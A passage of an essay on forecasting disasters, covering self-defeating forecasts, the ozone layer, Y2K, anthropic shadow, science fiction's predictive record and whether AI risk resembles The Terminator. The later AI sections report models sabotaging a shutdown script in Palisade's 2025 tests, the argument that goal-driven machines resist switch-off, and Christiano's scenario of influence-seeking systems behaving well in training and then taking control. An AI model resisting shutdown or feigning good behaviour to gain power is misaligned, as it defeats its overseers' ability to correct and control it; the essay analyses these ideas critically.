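The inspector can turn her warning into a prediction if she estimates the chance that the owner will act. Call this chance q. Then:

P(disaster) = q × P(disaster if people act) + (1 − q) × P(disaster if they do not)

If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the owner will repair the dam, q is 0.9. The chance of a burst is 0.9 × 5 per cent plus 0.1 × 50 per cent, or 9.5 per cent. She can therefore warn the town of a 50 per cent danger and, without contradicting herself, bet nine to one that the dam will hold.

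Suppose an engineer warns that each of a hundred dams has a 50 per cent chance of bursting if it isn't repaired, and the owners of ninety repair them. About five of the ten neglected dams will burst, as she warned, and so will four or five of the ninety repaired ones. A critic who compares the total of nine or ten with her figure of 50 per cent will wrongly conclude that she exaggerated fivefold. A fair assessor has to count the two groups separately.

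More than half of the remaining risk comes from the one chance in ten that the owner does nothing. Two engineers who agree about the concrete can therefore disagree widely about the danger because they have different opinions of the owner. If one of them lowers q to 0.5, her prediction rises to 27.5 per cent. The Unfolding Atlas essay recommends publishing both conditional figures, 50 per cent without action and 5 per cent with it, so that readers can see where the disagreement lies. According to the essay, some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from unstated assumptions about what companies and governments will do.

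### Can a forecast be accurate if it changes the outcome?

So far q has been fixed, but the owner may read the forecast before deciding. According to the Unfolding Atlas essay, some self-defeating predictions can't be accurate, because making them changes the outcome. A high forecast leads to repairs, which make a burst less likely, while a low one leads to neglect, which makes it more likely.

Suppose the chance that the owner acts is equal to the published forecast, f. Putting q = f into the formula gives:

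P(disaster) = 0.05f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5 − 0.45f

If the inspector publishes 50 per cent, the true chance falls to 27.5 per cent. If she then publishes 27.5 per cent, fewer owners act and the true chance rises to about 38 per cent. Publishing 38 per cent brings it down to about 33 per cent. The corrections get smaller each time, and the forecast settles where it equals the chance it produces. If f is that forecast, then f = 0.5 − 0.45f, so f = 0.5/1.45, or about 34 per cent, which is accurate even though publishing it changes what people do.

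Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that under quite general conditions there is a forecast that remains correct after people read it and react. Their example was the price of a commodity whose suppliers read the price forecast. Herbert Simon proved a similar result for election polls in the same year. The proofs require the outcome to stay within fixed limits, as a probability does between 0 and 100 per cent, and to depend continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

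Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, so forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays within the square must touch this diagonal. In the example of the dam, the line starts at 50 per cent on the left, ends at 5 per cent on the right, and crosses the diagonal at 34 per cent.

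Continuity fails if people act only above some threshold. Suppose the owner repairs the dam only if the forecast is at least 30 per cent. The true chance is then 50 per cent after any forecast below 30 and 5 per cent after any other, so no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem in a pandemic, where a government imposes social distancing only if forecast infections are high enough. Forecasters sometimes call this the prophet's dilemma.

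Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts solve the problem, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing the action it conditions on. "Fifty per cent without repairs, 5 per cent with them" stays true whatever the owner decides. It might stop being true if the forecast also drove the best engineers away, because repairs by worse engineers would leave more than a 5 per cent risk.

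Forecasters can also keep a single published figure if they choose it partly at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that they can then achieve calibration even when people's reactions change abruptly at a threshold. With the threshold at 30 per cent, an inspector of many dams could publish a figure just below 30 for five-ninths of them and exactly 30 for the rest. Half of the first group and a twentieth of the second would burst, an average of 30 per cent across all the dams. But her figure would be badly wrong for each individual dam. The method also depends on learning from many repeated cases, so it is of little use for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

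A forecaster may not be able to find an accurate forecast even when one exists, because she has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, thinks public forecasters may never know this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found a limit to the 1954 result. In a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

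Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make matters worse. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that the usual scoring methods sometimes reward a forecast that doesn't match the true chance once it is published. If the inspector loses points in proportion to the square of her error, she gets her best expected score for the dam by publishing 38 per cent, although the true chance would then be 33 per cent. Exaggerating a little gets her more repairs, which make the outcome less uncertain and so easier to predict.

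The most accurate forecast is not the most useful one either. Publishing a forecast of 34 per cent leaves the town with that chance of a flood, whereas announcing certain disaster would cut the risk to 5 per cent if the owner still believed it. But if an inspector announces certain disaster for every dam, owners will soon ignore her. She can avoid both problems by publishing the conditional figures.

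### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere. There, sunlight would break them up and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The warning was right about the kind of harm, but scientists were unsure of its size. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy only 2 to 4 per cent of the world's ozone. The next year, British researchers reported that the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a loss nobody had predicted.

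In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the production of CFCs, and they later tightened the limits so that rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. Because the damage had already begun, there is direct evidence that the danger was real. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest.

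The treaty's effect is also measurable. Stations around the world recorded rising levels of the main CFCs until the 1990s or early 2000s and falling levels since. The measurements are good enough to detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had gone up again. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the treaty by simulating a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their 2009 study, that world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. In the real world, a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the globe and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

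The simulation is strong evidence that the warning was sound, but it assumes that without the Montreal Protocol, governments would have kept allowing CFCs while half of the ozone layer disappeared and skin cancer spread. They would more likely have acted later, after much more damage. The treaty's benefit is therefore the difference between early and late action, which is smaller than the difference between the two worlds in the study. Conditions were also favourable by Schubert's standards. Only a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and anyone could see the hole on a satellite map.

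### The year 2000 computer bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, but ground computers that processed images from American spy satellites failed for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

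The Y2K bug was real. When programmers set clocks forward in tests, some systems failed. People disagree about how much harm the repairs prevented. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries that prepared late or spent much less, including Italy, Russia and South Korea, fared about as well as the United States and Britain. So did many small businesses and schools that had done little.

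The repaired dam could not provide this kind of evidence, which could be very strong. If ten neglected dams each had an independent 50 per cent chance of bursting, the chance that all ten would hold would be about one in a thousand. If all ten held, the town would have good reason to think that the inspector had exaggerated.

But each country's results depended partly on work done in others. Much of the world used the same software, and when a large American company corrected a program, its customers elsewhere could install the new version. In the dam example, this would be like a repair upstream that protected every dam below it. Countries that started late could also copy methods that others had already tested. Some countries relied less on computers, and some did more work in the last months of 1999 than early surveys of their readiness had suggested.

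These replies explain part of the result, but the comparison still counts against the most frightening scenarios. If the bug had been likely to bring down power grids or banking systems wherever preparation was patchy, at least one poorly prepared country should have had a serious breakdown. Many small organisations could probably have waited and repaired what failed. The early work was easier to justify for large banks and other organisations whose old programs nobody else would fix. Schubert cites the bug as an example of sleepwalk bias, but it is a weaker example than the ozone layer because nobody has a good measurement of what would have happened without the repairs.

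### Extinctions that nobody could record

Some researchers think the historical record is misleading about human extinction, because nobody can look for past extinctions the way a town can look for neglected dams that burst. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because any observer has to live on a planet that escaped them.

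Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, use the example of a giant volcanic eruption to show how people who judge a risk by their own past can underestimate it. Suppose the chance of an eruption in any million years is 50 per cent, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 45 have one that kills everyone, and 5 have one with survivors. People remain in 55 worlds, and they find an eruption in their past in only 5 of those, or 9 per cent. The true chance, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call the catastrophes hidden in this way the *anthropic shadow*. The gap between the observed and true chances grows with the deadliness of the event, and they conclude that we can learn nothing from history about events that nobody would survive.

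Ćirković and colleagues apply this argument mainly to natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, but also to one technology, the particle accelerator. Physicists had asked whether an accelerator might set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. Hut and Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other result.

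Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that survival is evidence that the danger is low, and that this exactly cancels the supposed bias. For example, suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven million-year periods and want to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. As before, each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Among worlds that survive all eleven periods, 39 per cent of the high-risk ones would have exactly one eruption on record, compared with 10 per cent of the low-risk ones. This favours the high risk by a factor of about 4. The argument for the shadow uses only this comparison and leaves out the evidence from survival.

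But only about 1 in 700 high-risk worlds would survive for eleven periods, compared with 39 per cent of low-risk worlds, so survival favours the low risk by a factor of about 280. Taken together, the evidence favours the low risk by a factor of about 70. An observer who counted eruptions from a safe distance would get the same answer.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the EA Forum, supports Thomas's conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. If she survives the first shot, she should keep the same gun for the second. Always keeping the gun gives her about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while always switching gives her about a 0.1 per cent chance. A player who thought she could learn nothing from her survival would see no reason to prefer either plan.

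Thomas finds that the shadow returns only if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and we treat ourselves as a random draw from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history as we do. He acknowledges that his argument depends on a choice about how to reason from one's own existence, which philosophers still dispute. But the roulette example makes it hard to believe that survival is no evidence at all.

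If the critics are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against a danger, though recent technologies have had little time to cause one. If the chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone had been 5 per cent a year since 1945, humanity would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving until 2026, so its survival is strong evidence against a figure that high. But survival is only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent a year as at 1 per cent. The risk may also have been low partly because people took the warnings seriously and kept the weapons under control, in which case it could rise if they stopped.

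## How well has fiction foreseen dangerous technology?

H. G. Wells was one of the first people to describe a nuclear war. In his novel *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, thirty-one years before Hiroshima, aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on European capitals. Physicists already knew that radioactive elements hold an enormous amount of energy, but nobody could release it quickly. Wells took the science from the chemist Frederick Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium* and dedicated the novel to it.

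### The atomic bombs of 1914

In the novel, a scientist called Holsten first releases atomic energy in 1933. Power stations start using atomic engines in 1953, and a world war breaks out in 1956. Two French airmen attack the imperial headquarters in Berlin from a single aeroplane. By then a person can carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, and the battlefields stay radioactive long after the war.

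Wells was right that atoms would yield a new kind of weapon, that one aircraft could carry it to a city, and that it would leave radioactivity behind. Two of his dates also look close. An American reactor first produced electricity in 1951, two years before the date he gave for Holsten's engines. Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie made the first artificial radioactive elements in January 1934, a few weeks after the date he gave for Holsten's discovery. But a real atomic bomb depends on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. By that comparison, Wells was five years early.

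Wells's atomic bombs work nothing like real ones. Each is a black ball two feet across, which an airman sets off by biting away a celluloid stud and then heaves over the side. It keeps exploding for weeks or even years, giving off half its energy in the first seventeen days and half the remainder in the next seventeen. As it explodes, it bores into the ground and forms a small volcano. He also imagined atomic cars and private aeroplanes, with gold as a waste product of the engines. After the war, the world's leaders meet and agree to form a single government. In a 1921 preface, Wells admitted that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits".

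### Leo Szilard reads the novel

The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in Berlin in 1932. It impressed him, but he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". A year later he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". While thinking about this as he crossed a London street, Szilard saw how it might be done. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, which would give off four neutrons, and so on.

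In the spring of 1934, Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction. He knew from H. G. Wells's fiction what it could lead to, so he kept the patent secret by assigning it to the British Admiralty. There was little to hide at that stage, because he knew of no element that could sustain the reaction, and his favourite candidate, beryllium, turned out to be unsuitable. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that uranium could be split, and he recalled that everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me".

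Szilard now wanted physicists to keep their results from the Germans. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem in New York, said "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if they might die of it. As Szilard tells it, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions, much as Nesse's impala does.

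The novel had given Szilard a kind of harm to think about but no evidence that it was likely, and he was right not to treat the story as evidence. He learned that the harm was likely only from laboratory results. Because he had thought about the consequences for years, he then acted sooner than most of his colleagues. But he also helped the United States to build the weapon he had learned to fear from Wells. In the summer of 1939 he helped to prepare the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb and urged more American research.

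### Why famous successes prove little

Popular lists of stories that came true prove little, because lucky guesses alone could fill them. Quartz, for example, lists twenty works of fiction whose predictions it considers remarkably precise. If 2,000 stories each made one guess about future technology, and each guess had a 1 per cent chance of coming true, about twenty would come true by luck.

Some of the successes are too detailed to be luck alone. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), people have networked computers at home that answer their questions, and one machine begins telling them how to commit crimes. The University of Warwick attributes many such successes to extrapolation from the physics and trends of the time, in a page on prescience in science fiction. Wells extrapolated from Soddy's book in the same way. But other writers extrapolated just as sensibly and were wrong,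 and lists of successful predictions leave them out.

Fiction's failed predictions can be embarrassing. Isaac Asimov's story "Everest", in which no climber would ever conquer the mountain, appeared about seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had climbed it. Asimov denied having any powers of prophecy, according to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*. The novelist Charles Stross, whom Werdmuller (2024) quotes in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying ...*, says that writers like him are trying to earn a living and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental".

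### A count of 458 predictions

Nobody has counted the successes and failures in a fair sample of science fiction. The closest thing is a 2022 study of what three science fiction writers predicted in their non-fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned it from the consultancy Arb Research. He writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted to study thoughtful people who were not famous for being right. He remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up, and got Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

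Arb's researchers collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. They searched these for predictions about technology and, with the help of contractors, marked each one as right, wrong or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually gave them the average time span of that writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky then kept only those with a time span of at least thirty years.

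The table's percentages exclude ambiguous cases. The column for economic and cultural effects covers every prediction that was not purely about what technology would be able to do.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | All | Technology only | Economic and cultural effects | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
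| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

Karnofsky rounds these results to about half for Asimov and Clarke and about 35 per cent for Heinlein. He found Asimov's successes the most impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. But he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his seventeen difficult predictions right, and he contradicted himself by predicting both that people would conquer the common cold and that they would still be looking for a cure.

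### Is half right a good score?

A score of 50 per cent could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicts every year that a certain dam will hold may be right 99 times in 100 and know nothing about dams. Heinlein, for example, got credit for saying that nobody would travel in time. Arb's difficulty ratings help a little, but the raters already knew what had happened, which can make a correct prediction look obvious. A proper benchmark would be the score of an ordinary well-informed person who answered the same questions in 1964, but nobody has that score. Karnofsky says he had to rely on his own judgement. He was also arguing at the time that AI could make this the most important century in human history, so he had some interest in finding that people can see far ahead.

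The scores are also partly a matter of opinion. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using much the same rules. In a typical run, the model and Arb's researchers scored ten of the same predictions and agreed on seven. Ten is a very small sample, but ambiguous predictions leave room for such disagreements. Counting every ambiguous case against Asimov would lower his score from 44 to 35 per cent, and counting them all in his favour would raise it to 56.

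The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. He checked the predictions of futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that all of them had poor records. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10 per cent. Others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Luu's figure for Kurzweil came from checking a list on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited when crediting Kurzweil with 86 per cent.

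Luu gave his only perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. This is the dam problem again, since Caplan chose questions on which caution usually wins. Luu's more useful finding is that the people who did badly tended to explain everything with one big idea, such as endless exponential growth, and didn't study their past mistakes. The more accurate forecasters knew a particular field very well. Luu chose the accurate group from memory because he already thought they had done well, so his finding is a suggestion to test on other forecasters.

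Low scores would matter less if the forecasters had been suitably unsure. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, is one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. About 45 per cent of its forecasts came true. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser thinks that Kahn and Wiener meant to be 90 to 95 per cent confident, in which case they were badly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still have ideas worth hearing. By the smoke-detector principle, a danger with a 45 per cent chance of being real deserves attention even if the person who warned of it was certain.

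### Better at machines than at societies

Muehlhauser read many old predictions and histories of invention, and he gives his impressions in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thinks educated opinion nearly always underestimates what technology will be able to do, while futurists are much more accurate but tend to expect advances too soon. Like everyone else, futurists show little ability to predict what a technology will do to society or which products people will want. One reader of his post gave the example of airships. Engineers eventually built them, but hardly anyone foresaw how little use they would be in war or how dangerous for passengers.

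Muehlhauser calls for a systematic survey, and Arb's figures provide a small one. All three writers predicted technology more accurately than its economic and cultural effects. The difference is largest for Asimov and smallest for Clarke. Clarke's sample is by far the biggest, so the true gap may be modest.

Even a writer who correctly imagines a machine may be a poor guide to the harm it will do, because a disaster is an effect on society. Wells got atomic energy roughly right in his novel by drawing on a book about radium, but he could not learn from any book what governments would do with it, and he imagined the world government he hoped for. Bloch likewise understood rifles better than he understood statesmen.

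### Fictional evidence

Arb left the three men's stories out of its count, and there are good reasons not to treat a story as a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objects when people bring *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* into a discussion of that danger. He calls this generalising from *fictional evidence*, which means treating events in a story as evidence about the real world.

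Yudkowsky first points out that fiction has to entertain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has observed that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Sudden extinction might be much more probable than a war in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. So films about the end of the world tend to show a long fight that people have some chance of winning.

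A careful viewer might try to correct for this, but a deeper problem is that a novelist has to choose what happens. A forecaster can give one outcome 30 per cent and another 45 per cent, or admit to having no idea. The novelist must decide which weapon the hero carries and which door the hero goes through, and needs no evidence for either choice. People then use the title as shorthand for all these choices. They ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* as if that were a single possibility, when it is a combination of hundreds of guesses.

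Yudkowsky thinks that when a problem has a vast number of possible answers, the hard part is finding the few that deserve attention. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of answers left. If it takes a hundred bits to pick out one scenario, a person needs about 98 just to have a reason to consider it, and only a few more to become nearly certain. Someone who starts from a film skips the first 98 and considers a scenario that a scriptwriter chose to sell tickets.

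People can treat a film as evidence without believing that its events are real. Viewers of *Terminator 2* did not take shelter on 29 August 1997, the date on which nuclear war begins in the film. But when someone suggests building a very intelligent machine, people object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it had really happened. Yudkowsky once did the same. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that connecting a brain to a computer wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his equipment, and then realised that he was treating the character as a real person.

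Psychologists have found a similar effect with numbers, which they call *anchoring*. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. If an irrelevant number can shift estimates this much, a gripping film might well shift them more.

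But a film isn't a number, and Yudkowsky's own examples are anecdotes. People can also discount what they have seen in films, as Pachur found with causes of death, though this may be harder for a disaster that nobody has lived through. Whether or not films have changed what people expect, a scriptwriter's decision that a machine starts a war is not evidence of what machines would do.

This is a reason not to use stories as evidence, but they can still suggest possibilities to investigate. Szilard took the possibility of atomic bombs from Wells, then waited for findings in physics before deciding whether to worry. A reader who knows a hundred different invented futures may also be less likely to fixate on one of them.

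### Why a detailed story is less likely than it feels

Suppose someone predicts that a dam will burst on a Sunday night in April, after nine days of rain, while the watchman is asleep. This is easier to picture than a prediction that the dam will burst at all, but it can't be more probable, because it describes only one of the ways the dam could burst.

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year, and another group the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together, even though an earthquake is only one possible cause of such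 a flood. The earthquake gave people a cause they could imagine, which made the flood seem more likely.

A long story can be improbable even if every part is plausible. If a scenario needs ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds each step likely may finish the book thinking the ending is about 80 per cent likely.

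The same arithmetic can also make a prediction seem less likely than it is. A sceptic can divide almost any prediction into ten steps, give each one an 80 per cent chance and conclude that the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. But if the first step happens, the rest may become much more likely. A dam with one serious crack, for example, probably has others. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the nine after it has a 95 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is about 50 per cent.

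People who worry about a disaster also have the better reply that many different routes can lead to it. An earthquake, bad concrete or a flood upstream could each burst the dam and submerge the town. The danger can therefore be serious even if each story of how it might happen is unlikely to come true. If five independent routes each have an 11 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 44 per cent.

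However, the routes have to be separate. If all five depend on the same eight steps and differ only in the last two, their total chance can't be higher than the chance of completing the shared steps, which is about 17 per cent, however many endings someone invents. Most stories about dangerous AI share at least two steps: people build machines more capable than themselves, and the machines have aims that people did not intend. Anyone who doubts either step will doubt nearly all the stories, and adding more like them won't change that.

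### Is the danger from AI like *The Terminator*?

In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer called Skynet, which runs the American defence network, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. It sends one back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. The chance that all this will happen is practically zero, as it is for any future described so precisely. Nobody needs to defend these details, because people who argue about the film are usually asking whether its central idea resembles the real danger.

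Many people who warn about AI say fiction has foreseen its dangers poorly. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity and attack with guns. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI. He thinks such images make people ask who would win the war between humans and machines, and overlook how many kinds of AI people could build and how much the outcome would depend on how they built the first ones.

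A blogger who writes as skluug replies that Piper's description doesn't match the film. Skynet never expresses hatred. In the first film, a soldier from the future says it "saw all people as a threat". In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down, and it fights back. AI researchers make a similar argument. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without malice or fear of death, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns against its crew for this reason after they discuss disconnecting it. The machines in *The Matrix* fit Piper's complaint better, because one of them gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

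Tests have already shown something like resistance to shutdown. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down mid-task. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained most of this, since the models complied when told that the shutdown took priority. A model that disables a script to finish its task still behaves more like HAL than a robot that hates people.

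The films also give a plausible account of why people would give a machine so much power. In *Terminator 2*, the American military first puts computers in charge of its stealth bombers, which fly perfectly without crews, and then gives them control of its nuclear weapons. Each decision looks reasonable because the machines have done well so far and the country has an armed rival. A real government in an arms race might reason the same way, for fear that a slower, safer system could lose.

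There is a stronger case that the films mislead people about how the disaster would unfold. Skynet becomes dangerous at 2:14 in the morning on a known date, so everyone can see when things went wrong and who the enemy is. It then fights a long war with guns and robots, which humans have a fair chance of winning. A machine much more intelligent than people would presumably avoid a fair fight. skluug accepts this and concludes that the real danger is, if anything, worse than *The Terminator*. The film probably leaves out superhuman intelligence because the war would otherwise end too quickly to fill a story.

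skluug goes too far in one respect. The essay argues that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. But people also write them because hostile robots make good films, and they would go on doing so if the danger were zero. A resemblance to *The Terminator* is therefore no evidence for a warning about AI. It is no evidence against one either, although many people seem to treat it that way.

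### Losing control without a villain

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people would probably not lose control to a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise and quickly seizes power. He described two other ways it might happen.

In one of them, people lose control gradually, without any machine rebelling. Computers become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but what people really want is often hard to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented, so a system it trains to lower the count may learn to discourage people from reporting. Similarly, companies appear richer than they are, and machines in politics learn to persuade voters better than they learn what is true. People notice that something is wrong and pass reforms, but they increasingly need the same kind of system to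 understand the problem. Eventually their own reasoning has little effect on where society goes.

The other scenario is more violent. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training. A system that seeks influence for its own sake may perform very well, because good behaviour is the best way to be trusted with more. Over time, many such systems come to run important parts of the economy and the armed forces. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail. Others stop cooperating, and people find that they can't take back control.

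A Vox article on these scenarios ran under a headline saying that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*. Christiano objected to part of the article. According to skluug, the journalist had taken "influence" to mean persuading people, whereas Christiano's main examples included control of the military. Christiano added that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator". Only the first scenario really lacks a villain, though the second doesn't involve a single machine that becomes self-aware and declares war.

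Christiano's scenarios are stories too, and he could not test them any more than a scriptwriter could. But he left out most of the details that a film needs, such as dates, heroes and the names of companies or machines, so fewer things have to happen for him to be right. He also gave reasons for each step, which readers can dispute. For example, they can question whether training would favour systems that seek influence.

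Fiction had reached a similar idea long before. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and depend on one vast machine for food, air and conversation. They gradually forget how to repair it, get used to its faults, and die when it breaks down. Samuel Butler's 1863 letter also described people gradually giving machines more power. These matches are weak evidence of foresight, because with so many stories written, at least one was bound to fit. Most people who think of dangerous AI picture Skynet instead, probably because Forster's story has no enemy to fight.

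## Do stories change what the public and governments expect?

A story that is poor evidence about technology can still change how people think about it. This change is difficult to measure because people choose what they watch. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who saw a film about a flood at their local cinema are worried about a nearby dam, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The film may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it. Researchers can question the same people before and after the film, but those people could also become more worried because a newspaper reported cracks in the dam that week. The best method is to choose at random who sees the film. That is impractical when a whole country is watching, so most experiments use short extracts.

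### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas City and survivors in a nearby town die of radiation sickness. More than 80 million people watched it, about a third of the population. Many people expected it to turn the public against the arms race.

Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans that evening, before and after the broadcast. As Crossen, Smith and colleagues reported in *Before and after the day after* (1986), the film did not change people's views of nuclear war or of American armaments. The researchers also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a change in President Reagan's favour. This may have had less to do with the film than with the interview ABC showed afterwards,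 in which Reagan's secretary of state defended the government's policy.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects by asking instead about people's feelings and their own part in preventing a war. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and were less keen to survive one. They also had less faith that they could help prevent it. Yet more of them said they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

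People felt more helpless but were not indifferent, which fits only half of Susan Sontag's theory that disaster films harden their audiences. Survey respondents can easily say they intend to act, though, and Crossen and colleagues saw no surge of activity.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the controversy around the film affected these people too. But within a few days of the broadcast, new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva. The survey had no comparison group that had missed this news, so it can't show how much of the gloom came from the film. Powell points out that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film aired.

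### Who goes to see a climate disaster?

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic and plunges the world into an ice age within days. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a study by the climate opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz, used one national survey a week before the film's release and another four weeks later, with extra people who had seen the film added to the second. Of the viewers, 83 per cent were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who hadn't seen the film. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could shut down the current or start an ice age.

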